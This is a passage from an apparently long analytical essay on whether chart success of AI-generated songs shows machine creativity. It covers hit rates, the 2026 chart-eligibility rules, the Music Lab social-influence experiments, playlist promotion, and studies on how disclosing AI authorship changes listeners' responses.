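| Expected number of hits | 0.23 | 3.4 |

The generator's best song is better, and it produces about 15 times as many hits, although each of its songs is nearly 70 times less likely to be a hit. Anyone who looked only at the charts would think it was the better songwriter.

The result depends on the generator's songs varying as much as the human ones. If their spread were only 0.7 of the human spread, the best of a million would be at about 2.4 (−1 + 0.7 × 4.86), well short of the best human song. According to research that Singla and colleagues describe, AI models tend to produce similar work across attempts, which is some reason to expect a narrower spread.

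Somebody also has to find the best song, and nobody can listen to a million. If r is again the correlation between the picker's judgement and the songs' true appeal, the picked song's average appeal is −1 + 4.86r for the generator's million and 3.24r for the human thousand. The generator's pick is better on average only if r is above about 0.62. Listeners' skips and saves may sort songs that accurately once the songs have thousands of plays, but most new songs never get that many.

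Suno claims that its users make as much music every two weeks as there is on Spotify, according to Billboard's December 2025 bulletin. If Spotify has about 100 million tracks, that is some 7 million songs a day, eight times Antonuccio's estimate for all AI music generators. Suno has a reason to overstate the number, but even a tenth of it would be several times the 90,000 songs a day that reach Deezer. People evidently keep most of the songs they make to themselves and presumably release the ones they like best.

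Professionals also select among outputs. The same bulletin reports that Nashville songwriters often run a song through Suno three or more times before they get a version they like, and then usually have to adjust it. The best of three attempts is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so even light use of the software gives its output an advantage over a typical first attempt.

### Hit rates

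The hit rate, the share of released works that reach a stated level of success, accounts for this difference in volume. For AI music, both the number of hits and the number of releases are uncertain. By mid-November 2025, Billboard had counted at least seven AI or AI-assisted songs on its charts, according to FOX 29's *Walk My Walk* (2025). Luminate (2026) has since flagged thousands of AI-generated items in its database, but warns that an unflagged song may still be AI. Because it screens the most-streamed songs first, its count of AI hits should be more complete than its count of other AI releases.

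If 90,000 AI tracks are uploaded to Deezer each day, roughly 33 million are released in a year. Seven hits among them would be one in 4.7 million. Even if Billboard had missed 99 per cent of the AI songs on its charts, the rate would be only about one in 47,000. Human musicians now release a similar number of tracks or fewer on Deezer's peak days, yet hundreds of their new songs enter the Hot 100 alone every year. AI music is much less likely to succeed per release.

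That comparison is unfair to the AI songs in some ways. Many of the 33 million exist only for bots to play, and few have a record label to promote them, so their low hit rate doesn't show that the typical AI song bores people who hear it. A better test of appeal would hold exposure equal, for example by comparing how many listeners saved AI and human songs that had each reached 10,000 new listeners. To judge the generator itself, hits should be counted as a share of all the songs it made, including the millions that users threw away.

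### The chart rules of 2026

In 2026 the recording industry began to keep AI songs off its charts. In January the Swedish branch of IFPI, the industry's international body, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart on the grounds that it was mainly AI-generated. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) quotes the song's team as replying that it came from a "human-driven creative process".

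On 29 July eleven record companies, including the three largest, Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed common chart rules for recordings made with generative AI (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). Such a recording could enter a chart only if the AI service was properly authorised, the track was "substantially human made" and there was no concern about manipulated streams. The next day IFPI (2026) adopted the rules for the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia, and began working with its national groups to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including those of France, Germany and South Korea. IFPI's full version also requires that the recording not break the AI service's terms of use, and that streaming services tell listeners about the AI wherever laws or industry standards require it. A chart must leave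 out a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the conditions.

Australia followed when ARIA (2026) announced on 25 August that wholly AI-generated tracks would be ineligible from the chart dated 31 August. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) called ARIA's phrase "substantially human made" "pretty vague", but according to Rock 102, ARIA specified that humans must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) adds that a song with a human singer and AI backing vocals could still qualify. ARIA can remove songs retrospectively and take back No. 1 awards, and artists can appeal. The AI-sung "Like a Prayer" is ineligible under the new rules. Its producer, Josh Fawaz, had updated the credits to disclose the AI vocals and drums, and ARIA told CBC News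 that it relied on information from the artist.

By the end of August, Billboard had committed to identifying and labelling AI songs on its charts but had adopted no rule against them. Luminate did not say whether its flags would affect eligibility. IFPI's list of participating charts includes neither Billboard nor the UK's Official Charts. An AI song could therefore still top the Hot 100 while being barred from the charts in Australia.

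The industry's main reason for the rules is that many generators learned from artists' recordings without permission. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, argued that a chart that rewarded such music would undermine the industry ARIA represents. IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, argued that charts exist to "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as to track sales. Both organisations also want to keep songs with faked streams out of the charts. These arguments concern fairness and the purpose of charts. None of them implies that listeners dislike AI songs, and the charts would hardly need the rules if listeners did. The companies behind the proposal also compete with AI songs for chart places, and some have licensing deals with AI firms, so they have a commercial interest in which tools count as authorised.

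Steve Canfield, writing for Hypebot, objects that the rules test the recording and ignore the song. The chart rules rely on the industry's labelling standard, which does not cover AI-written lyrics or compositions. Canfield thinks the gap has an honest explanation, because software can detect an AI vocal from traces in the audio, but no test can show whether a person or a machine wrote a chord progression. ARIA does require that humans wrote the song, but it has no way to check, so a singer who performs an AI-written song without disclosing it will pass. Xania Monet's songs would fail although a person writes the lyrics, and so would "The Adult I Dreamed Of", although two professional songwriters worked on it. The rules therefore sort songs by how they were recorded, which is the wrong criterion for working out how much originality machines have supplied to hit songs.

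Under the rules, later charts also can't be used to judge how popular AI songs are. If the 2027 ARIA charts contain no AI-sung hits, Australians may have lost interest in such songs or may be playing them more than ever. Herd says the charts will remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", and ARIA's code gives their purpose as reporting consumption accurately, but from 31 August they count only eligible music.

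Chart rules have hidden popular music before. According to the Miami Herald, the rapper YoungBoy Never Broke Again was already one of the biggest acts on YouTube when he still looked like an emerging star on Billboard's album chart, which did not count video streams until 2020. In 2019 Billboard removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart, though it was the biggest country song in America. In both cases other figures showed how popular the music was. Play counts could do this for AI songs if Luminate and the streaming services publish them for the songs they flag. A weekly Top 100 of AI songs has existed since January 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur, but it ranks them only against one another.

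Undisclosed AI use is harder to deal with. Fawaz's disclosure helped make his track ineligible, so the next producer with a convincing AI vocal has a good reason not to disclose it. If their song becomes a hit and nobody finds out, the chart will record it as a human success.

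## How far success depends on the work itself

Even a chart with no fake plays or missing songs would rank songs by how many people chose them, and people often choose a song because others already have. Once a song is a hit, its success tends to look inevitable. The only direct way to check whether it was would be to go back to the day of its release and see whether it became a hit again. Nobody can do that in the real music market, but in 2004 three researchers at Columbia University built a small one in which they could.

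### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, describe a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs and download the ones they liked. They recruited most of the visitors through Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers. So that nobody would choose a band for its fame, they drew bands at random from a music-hosting site, dropped any that toured widely or had a busy web page, and showed the remaining names to a student-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor, neither of whom recognised any.

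The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in the other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many times each song had been downloaded, counting only earlier visitors to the same world. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. A visitor clicked on a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and then decided whether to download it. Each world had about 700 visitors and was in effect a separate run of the same process.

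Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top, which made earlier visitors' choices much harder to ignore.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where every song has the same number of downloads, towards 1, where one song has them all. In the first experiment it was about 0.25 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second it was about 0.2 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares the rise in inequality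 from the first experiment's worlds to the second's with the gap in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

The songs' success also became harder to predict. With 48 songs, the average song gets about 2.1 per cent of the downloads. In the second experiment, a song's share typically differed by about 1.3 percentage points between one world and another, but by only 0.4 points between two random halves of the independent group. Watts wrote in The New York Times in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

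However, success was not random. Salganik and colleagues found that, if quality is measured by downloads in the independent group, the best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any other outcome was possible. Reaching No. 1 in one of these worlds was therefore good evidence that a song was not among the worst, but much weaker evidence that it was better than the songs ranked just below it.

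Outcomes that nobody could predict at the start became easier to predict once a world was under way. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, derived a rule that often identified the eventual winner early, and it also worked on similar data they had not used to build it. A good playlist or a news story that gives a song its first lead can therefore matter far more than the same help would later.

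### False rankings

In 2008 Salganik and Watts published a follow-up in which they let downloads build up for a while and then reversed the rankings in two worlds. The most popular song swapped its rank and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. Visitors then downloaded the falsely promoted songs more often than they otherwise would have.

The false rankings did not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had put the weaker one ahead, and in every pair the stronger song recovered some of its lost share. Among the later half of visitors, even the best song, which had started again from the bottom of a long scrolling page, got 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

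According to Van de Rijt, a lead lasts only if newcomers choose the leader at least as often as earlier visitors did. Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but A happens to get 95 per cent of the early downloads. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55 per cent of them will pick A. That is still a majority, but A's share of downloads falls from 95 per cent, so later visitors see less support for A, and B eventually takes the lead.

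The original Music Lab data fit this account. In the first experiment, the rank correlation between the worlds' downloads and the independent group's ranking averaged 0.63 in the first half of each run and 0.78 in the second half. The expected maximum for groups of that size was about 0.79. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, with an expected maximum of about 0.75. The worlds moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 cases. Sorting the list by popularity seems to have slowed this correction but did not prevent it.

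The most important result for real markets comes from van de Rijt's own experiment, in which people chose between two options in each of seven categories, including music, wallpaper and fictional election candidates. He gave the less preferred option a large false lead. When people could see both options, the better-liked one regained the lead every time. For music, the false counts made almost no difference. The less preferred option was chosen by 40.7 per cent of people who saw no counts and 40.3 per cent of those who saw counts favouring it.

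Van de Rijt then ran a version in which each person could choose only from what two earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the newcomer had no choice. The weaker option now stayed ahead in two of the seven categories, though not in music. He concludes that poor choices persist mainly when something stops people from trying the alternatives. Streaming services are closer to this version than to Music Lab, because most listeners will probably never hear a song that no playlist or recommendation includes, even if they would have liked it.

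### Choosing to listen and choosing to keep

Visitors to Music Lab decided whether to play each song and, after hearing it, whether to download it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected only the first decision. The download counts and the order of the list changed which songs people tried, but in every group about the same share of the people who played a given song downloaded it.

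A song's position made a large difference to whether visitors played it. In the second experiment, according to Salganik and Watts, visitors to the eight worlds had almost a 50 per cent chance of playing whichever song was at the top, but only about a 5 per cent chance of playing one in the middle. Alex Pentland, one of Krumme's co-authors, told MIT News that country stores had used position in the same way in 1904: "They put certain things up front so you'd see them."

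The titles also affected which songs people chose to play, since visitors to the independent group had only names such as "Baseball Warlock v1" and "Trapped in an Orange Peel" to go on. Krumme and colleagues found that how often people clicked on a title had almost no relation to how often they downloaded the song after hearing it (R² = 0.012, so one accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the other). The independent group's downloads therefore reflected good titles as well as good music, which complicates their use as the original measure of the best songs.

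A third experiment seems to contradict the finding about the second decision. Its 2,930 visitors were older and more international, and those who could see the counts downloaded 19.3 per cent of the songs they played, compared with 14.3 per cent in the independent group. Popularity may have made them like the music more, but the counts also steered them towards songs that more listeners wanted to keep, which would raise the average even if no individual song's rate changed. The averages alone cannot show which explanation is right, though Krumme and colleagues' song-by-song analysis of the earlier experiments favours the second.

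Krumme and colleagues also used their model to simulate a much longer run. After 100,000 plays, people downloaded about 51 songs for every 100 they played, up from 39 in a run of normal length, because better songs had moved to where people would find them. The differences between worlds shrank by only about a third, though. The longer run gave listeners better music on average, but luck still played a considerable part in which good songs became most popular.

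Anonymous counts are a weak kind of influence. People may keep a song because their friends love it and they want to share it. Krumme and colleagues accept that in real markets this could affect whether people keep a song as well as whether they try it.

### Exposure and appeal

The two decisions lead to a simple formula:

uptake = exposure × appeal.

Exposure is how many people encounter a work at all, and appeal, as before, is the share of them who keep, buy or replay it. Suppose 10,000 people hear song A and 5 per cent download it, while 1,000 people hear song B and 30 per cent download it:

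A: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 downloads
B: 1,000 × 0.30 = 300 downloads.

A finishes higher on the chart, although a person who hears B is six times as likely to want it. With A's exposure and the same appeal, B would have had 3,000 downloads. But its appeal might well have fallen as more people heard it, since the first thousand people to find an obscure song are often the ones most likely to enjoy it.

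A's lead over B is larger in streams than in downloads, because a first play counts whether or not the listener liked the song. If everyone who keeps a song plays it ten more times, A gets 10,000 + (500 × 10) = 15,000 streams and B gets 1,000 + (300 × 10) = 4,000. A then leads by nearly four to one in streams, compared with less than two to one in downloads. First plays make up two-thirds of A's streams and a quarter of B's.

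Appeal is the factor in the formula that depends most on the work, so it is the one that matters for the argument from hits. The main confounds can affect either factor.

### Promotion and playlists

Promotion works mainly by raising exposure, and streaming services have made its effect measurable. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2021), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, found that inclusion on Spotify's own playlists had large effects on a song's success. One of their methods uses cut-offs such as the one in Spotify's Global Top 50, which lists the 50 most-streamed songs. The song in 51st place is almost as popular as the one in 50th but is left off the list. According to VoxEU's *Platforms promotion and product discovery*, streams drop by about 6 per cent between those two ranks, and about 4 points of that drop are due to the list itself. A song typically stays on the list for about 50 days, which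 adds around 3 million streams. A chart therefore increases the popularity it records, much as the download counts did in Music Lab.

Using data from 2017 to 2020, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2025) found that placement on Spotify's new-music playlists causes a large increase in a song's streams. They also found that Spotify's own playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success seemed to justify, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Two equally appealing songs could therefore have had quite different audiences, depending on who chose the songs for the playlists.

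Playlists differ greatly in how much they increase a song's streams. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* reports that songs on the most-followed fifth of playlists gained 21.6 per cent in streams, while songs on the least-followed fifth gained nothing. In the researchers' simulations, the average placement raised a song's revenue about 7 per cent above its usual level over 90 days, and about 2 per cent over the next 90. Most of the gain disappeared when the promotion ended, which suggests that many of the extra listeners had not become attached to the song.

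Exposure does little for music that nobody likes. MCA Records spent $2.2 million producing and marketing the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months, according to Salganik and Watts. They also cite an estimate that major labels lose money on 90 per cent of the artists they sign. Labels and playlist editors try to promote songs they expect people to like, so heavy promotion is itself weak evidence of appeal, which a sceptic would ignore by dismissing every promoted song.

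Promotion can inflate or depress the audience figures for AI music. Playlists helped the Velvet Sundown find its audience, while Deezer's recommendation policy limits the exposure of AI tracks.

### Fame

An artist's existing fame raises exposure because fans look for new work and journalists write about it. It may raise appeal too, if people enjoy a song more because of who is singing. The effect of fame is easier to see when a famous author publishes under a pseudonym. J. K. Rowling published the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* in 2013 as Robert Galbraith, and it had sold only about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when a newspaper revealed that she had written it. Within days it reached the top of Amazon's bestseller list, with its text unchanged. The revelation certainly multiplied the book's exposure, but sales figures cannot show whether readers also liked it better once they knew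 who wrote it.

Fame might also affect what people do after they encounter something. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* analyses a month of Japanese-language social media posts. When influential users passed on other people's popular posts, each viewer was more likely to repost them than when ordinary users passed them on. The top 1 per cent of users accounted for more than half of the views and reposts at this stage. In the formula's terms, fame was associated with an increase in both exposure and something like appeal. However, influential users may be better at spotting posts that will spread, and reposting a message is different from loving a song.

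Salganik and Watts suggest another way that fame can lead to more fame. People like to hear what their friends and even strangers are hearing, because it gives them something to talk about. Part of the pleasure of a hit song therefore comes from its popularity, and an equally good but obscure song lacks that appeal.

### Curiosity

The curiosity effect is extra exposure of an unusual kind. People who read that a machine has topped a chart may play the song once to find out what it sounds like, with no intention of keeping it. Suppose 20,000 people come across an AI song in the ordinary way and 10 per cent save it, and then a news story brings 200,000 curious listeners, of whom 1 per cent save it:

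20,000 × 0.10 = 2,000 saves
200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 saves.

Curiosity has doubled the song's saves to 4,000 and multiplied its listeners by eleven to 220,000, so its average save rate has fallen from 10 per cent to 1.8 per cent. An observer would overrate the song by looking only at total saves and badly underrate it by looking only at the average save rate.

There is little direct evidence of how much curiosity about AI adds to a song's audience, because it would require knowing why people pressed play. The best clue is how long people keep listening, since someone who is only curious has little reason to come back. By that standard, curiosity explains less of the success of the Australian "Like a Prayer", which had a long chart run, than it does for a song that charts during a week of headlines and then disappears. Curiosity should also weaken as AI songs become common, so it explains the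 hits of 2025 better than later ones.

### Niche

A song's appeal depends on who hears it. When Salganik and Watts repeated their second experiment with older and more international visitors, 46 of the 48 songs were downloaded less often per play than they had been by the mostly teenage audience. The songs' ranking also changed. "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but among the older visitors it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The correlation between the two audiences' independent choices was only 0.37. Someone who releases an AI song can therefore improve its chances by aiming it at people who already like that kind of music, without improving the song.

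Choosing a niche can also lower the standard for success, since a few thousand downloads can top a specialist chart. Background music can lower it too. A student who leaves a piano playlist running for three hours generates dozens of full plays, but these show only that the student was never annoyed enough to skip a track. AI may be especially well suited to such music. In the unlabelled comparison described earlier, most listeners preferred Suno's calm track to the human one, but most did not prefer its upbeat track.

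A well-chosen niche is not necessarily an unfair advantage. Music that helps people sleep has value if they sleep, and human musicians choose their niches too. The confound arises when someone takes success in one niche as evidence about music in general.

### What platform data could correct

Streaming services hold records that outsiders do not, including how each listener reached a song and what they did next. These would allow better comparisons:

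| Confound | Comparison that would help | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Saves per new listener for songs that reached similar numbers through the same playlist | Songs higher on the playlist reach people in a different mood or with more patience |
| Fame | Saves among people who had never played the artist before | Many of them will know the name anyway |
| Curiosity | Return visits a month later, separated by how people first arrived | Nobody records why a person pressed play |
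| Niche | Saves and skips compared with other songs for the same use or genre | The result may not carry over to other audiences |

Promotion is the easiest factor to correct for, because streaming services record which playlist each play came from. Success in a niche is also fairly easy to allow for, if nobody generalises from it. Fame and curiosity are harder, since both can affect how a listener hears the song as well as whether they hear it. An outsider with only stream totals and chart positions can correct for little beyond the size of the chart.

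A service could do better still by placing new AI and human songs by unknown artists in the same genre at random positions in the same playlist, then comparing how many people saved each one. That would recreate Music Lab's independent group with listeners who had not signed up for a study.

### Predicting success from the recording

Another approach is to test how well a computer can predict a song's success from its sound alone. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this works for human hits. *Modelling song popularity as a contagious process* lists studies on both sides, including one that found that Billboard No. 1s had different instrumentation from songs that never rose above 90th place. Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, analysed more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015.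 Those that reached the charts tended to be happier, more party-like and less relaxed than the rest. The recording therefore matters, but many songs with these qualities never chart.

Songs on AI music sites offer a different test, because few of them have a famous singer or a record label behind them. *APEX* trains a model on about 211,000 songs made with Suno and Udio to predict a song's streams and likes from its audio alone. The researchers ranked songs by streams and likes instead of using raw totals, so that a few huge hits would not dominate. The model also predicts five aesthetic scores: coherence, musicality, memorability, clarity and naturalness. The target values for these scores came from another model trained on expert ratings.

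On songs that the model had not seen, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.35 for streams and 0.41 for likes. Squaring these gives a rough measure of how much of the variation the predictions account for, about 12 per cent for streams and 17 per cent for likes. The remainder includes differences in exposure, luck, and anything in the music that the model failed to pick up, so the 12 per cent is not the share of success that depends on the song.

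The researchers then tested whether predicted popularity could identify the winners of 1,259 blind battles on Music Arena. They scored the predictions by AUC, the measure on which 0.5 is chance:

| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Predicted likes alone | 0.518 |
| Predicted streams alone | 0.557 |
| Best classifier using predicted streams and likes | 0.614 |
| Best classifier when aesthetic scores were added | 0.642 |

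With this many battles, chance alone could easily produce a score two or three points from 0.5, so predicted likes were not useful on their own. Predicted streams were slightly better than guessing. Adding the aesthetic scores improved all five types of classifier the researchers tried, though one gained only 0.001. The best classifier scored 0.686 on instrumental tracks but only 0.560 on songs with vocals. The researchers attribute the gap to flaws in AI singing that their audio analysis has trouble detecting.

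The low scores are weaker evidence of a gap between popularity and preference than they seem. The test used predicted likes, and the predictions were poor, so real likes might have matched the voters' choices better. Likes and streams also don't measure appeal by themselves, since both rise with the number of people who come across a song. The Suno and Udio collections include both counts for every song, so the researchers could divide likes by streams and test whether that rough estimate of appeal is easier to predict from the sound.

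## What changes when listeners know a work is AI-made

A model such as *APEX* uses only the recording. Listeners also have beliefs about the recording, and unless something makes them suspicious, they usually assume that a person made it. That assumption was wrong for the early audience of the Velvet Sundown and probably for most of what people heard on "Rubberz". To measure how much beliefs about origin matter, researchers play people the same music and vary what they say about who or what made it.

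### Disclosure and willingness to pay

In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report three studies with German-speaking participants. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before generative AI was widely discussed, and found no clear rejection of AI music. The second, in 2024, had 425 people judge electronic dance songs and playlists, some with vocals and some without. Those who knew that AI had generated the music judged it no worse than those who did not.

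The third study, with 1,248 regular listeners to pop and electronic dance music, added songs by people. The researchers separately varied whether a song was made by AI or by people and whether they told participants which it was. They asked how likely participants were to listen to the song again and measured how much they would pay to hear it.

Listeners who knew nothing about the songs' origins generally could not tell the AI ones from the human ones. They slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay about as much for them. Disclosure lowered both their wish to hear an AI song again and the amount they would pay, mainly among the pop listeners. (In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement write that listeners found the AI songs "superior", which is stronger than the slight preference in the paper's abstract.)

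The difference between pop and dance music fits other evidence. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which an AI credit did not consistently lower people's liking for electronic pieces but did lower it for classical pieces that sounded human. An AI credit may do the most harm when it conflicts with what people expect of the genre. Dance-music fans have listened to drum machines for decades. Part of a country song's appeal may be the hard life behind the voice, so disclosure could hurt an act like Breaking Rust more than a dance producer. This is a guess, since none of these experiments used country music.

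Unlike some other tests of pop, the study described in PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* found no bias against songs labelled as AI-generated. Listeners who heard these songs reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy than listeners who heard songs credited to a human composer. People impressed that a machine can make pop songs at all would be expected to report interest and awe, so curiosity about the technology may have hidden a penalty.

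Results also depend on what the AI label is compared with. An experiment that compares an "AI" label with a "human" label measures the penalty for the AI label combined with any bonus for the human one. Stammer and colleagues found that people liked music labelled as AI-made no less than unlabelled music. Friedrichsen and colleagues also compared an AI label with no label, which is the relevant comparison for a song that became popular when nobody had labelled it.

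### Engagement and endorsement

Many people imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, tested whether an AI label makes this less likely. They played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 American adults. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketèlbey. The program AIVA composed the other four, each modelled on one of the human pieces and matching its key and tempo. While a clip played, participants saw either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was wrong half the time.

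Participants imagined a story for 57 per cent of the clips labelled as human-made and 50 per cent of those labelled as AI-made. They also rated the stories slightly less engaging when the clip was labelled as AI-made, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the clip made no detectable difference, so the Beethoven clip inspired fewer stories when it was labelled as AI-made.

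Wu and Holmes suspect that people hear less intention in music they think no person wrote. In an earlier experiment, they played six clips, all by human composers, to 99 people and asked whether a human or a computer had composed each one. The more confident participants were that a computer had composed a clip, the less likely they were to have imagined a story. This link disappeared once Wu and Holmes controlled for how strongly participants had sensed an intent to express something in the music.

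These effects are modest. Two preliminary studies replaced the bare labels with longer descriptions of the composer and found mostly non-significant differences, but the studies were too small to rule out an effect. A listener who imagines no story may still be happy to play the same piano track every evening.

*Liking Without Endorsing*, by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe of the University of Dayton, distinguishes enjoying AI music from endorsing it. People expected to enjoy AI music less, and 88 per cent said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), that preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening, and people rated an AI-generated song as highly as one labelled "human-made". They were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse the AI music by replaying it, sharing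 it or looking up the artist. Poe's explanation is that "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it." Embarrassment would explain their reluctance to share a song, but it poorly explains their reluctance to replay it, which they can do alone.

With music, the penalty for AI authorship faded once people had listened, but with writing it persisted after they had read the text. When the university's summary says that "the effect did not appear" in a parallel test with poetry, it is referring to this recovery, according to the paper's abstract. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) likewise describes a bias against AI writing that proved very hard to shift. Edelblum and Poe argue that people respond to music mainly through feeling, which leaves less room for the author's identity to matter. If they are right, an AI-written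 novel should lose more readers through disclosure than an AI song loses listeners.

A loss of 15 to 25 per cent in endorsement may sound survivable, but the effects of sharing compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each listener brings in 0.9 new listeners on average. A song that starts with 1,000 listeners will eventually reach

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 people.

If disclosure makes people 20 per cent less likely to share the song, each listener brings in only 0.72 new ones, and the total is

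1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3,600 people.

The audience shrinks by almost two-thirds, even though everyone who hears the song enjoys it as much as before. A song that spreads mainly through playlists would lose less.

### When people guess who made a work

Most works on the internet carry no reliable label, so people judge for themselves who made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how these judgements relate to what people like. They used results from a 2024 test run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people said whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them. The organiser chose well-regarded human works and screened out AI images with obvious faults, such as deformed hands. The median participant got 60 per cent right.

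Afterwards participants named their favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had also judged whether a human or AI made it. They thought their favourite was human-made 77 per cent of the time, while people with other favourites thought the same pictures were human-made 55 per cent of the time. The gap was still 22 percentage points after Chen and colleagues allowed for how human each picture looked to participants overall and how readily each person answered "human". It was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, and it was positive for all 50 pictures. AI had made 56 per cent of the favourites, slightly more than its share of the test.

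Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI-made favourite, and four-fifths of these believed a human had made it. Of those with the highest opinion, 60 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and a little over half of these believed a human had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, or they may enjoy it first and conclude that a human made it because they do not expect a machine to move them. Chen and colleagues call the second possibility the "beauty-is-human" inference.

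They found some support for both in data from an earlier experiment, which used five poems by poets such as Chaucer and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. One group of 230 people rated each poem and then guessed who had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it. They were often wrong, because they had rated the AI poems higher on average (5.3 against 4.2). Readers could have suspected who the author was before they rated a poem, so the order of the questions doesn't show that the liking came first.

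Other participants saw an author's name with each poem. Those who saw a poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who saw them credited to an AI program. In the group without names, people rated poems they took for human 0.89 points higher than poems they took for AI. So a belief about authorship can change ratings by almost enough to explain that gap, although some of the 0.81 points may be due to the poets' fame.

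The picture test also gives mixed evidence. The gap was 25 points among people who most disliked AI art and 17 points among those who most admired it, as one would expect if belief drives enjoyment. But the admirers have less reason to prefer a picture because they believe a person made it, so their 17-point gap suggests that enjoyment also shapes belief. Alternatively, people may give matching answers to be consistent, or may sense an intention behind a picture that makes them both like it and think a person made it.

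An experiment could separate the main explanations by adding a source of pleasure unrelated to the picture, such as pleasant background music, and pointing this source out to half the participants. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and calling it human-made. If they first believe a human made the picture and then like it more, the reminder should make little difference.

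Chen and colleagues' participants were all readers of one blog. They named a favourite only after judging whether each picture was made by a human or AI, so some may have picked from those they had already decided were human. Still, the unlabelled music test described earlier had a similar result, with nearly everyone who preferred Suno's calm track thinking a human had made it.

### Whether a hidden origin makes a fair test

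When listeners did not know that a hit was AI-made, its value as evidence of machine creativity depends on the direction of cause. On one view, concealment makes the whole market a blind test. Listeners who think the Velvet Sundown is a real band cannot judge it more harshly or more kindly for being AI, so it has to win them over with its music. Their belief also gives the band no advantage over its rivals, because they assume those are human too.

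The opposing view is that the audience was partly valuing a person who did not exist. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed *The Supper at Emmaus*, a forgery by Han van Meegeren, as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Few people would call its reception a fair test of van Meegeren's talent. An unknown AI band benefits far less from its listeners' mistake than the forgery did from Vermeer's name, but it does benefit from their belief that somebody felt what the singer is singing about.

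Human-made works also benefit from listeners' belief that a person made them, but in their case the belief is true. If two market stalls sell jumpers as hand-knitted and only one is honest, equal sales show that the jumpers look and feel equally good, but not that customers would pay as much for jumpers they knew were machine-knitted.

Much of this dispute is about whether having a human maker counts among a song's qualities. Someone who holds the product view of creativity will say it doesn't, and can accept a hidden hit as evidence that people chose the song for its qualities. Someone who holds the process view may say that listeners were mistaken about the thing they valued most. The experiments can't settle that, but they suggest how much a hidden hit's success depends on listeners believing that a human made it. In the Dayton study, disclosure did little or nothing to reduce people's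 enjoyment of AI songs after listening, so most of the pleasure in a hidden hit probably doesn't depend on that belief. More of its uptake may, because people in both the Dayton and the German experiments were less willing to play a song again when they knew it was AI-made.

The two views also make different predictions about what happens when the origin comes out:

| What to look at | If the hit was a fair test | If the success was partly borrowed |
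|---|---|---|
| Replays by people who had already saved the song | Fall no faster than for similar human songs | Fall soon after those people find out |
| Saves per new listener | About the same whether or not the listener knows | Lower among listeners who know |
| Genre | Little difference | Larger losses where the singer's life is part of the appeal |
| Opinion of AI | Little difference | Larger losses among people who dislike AI |

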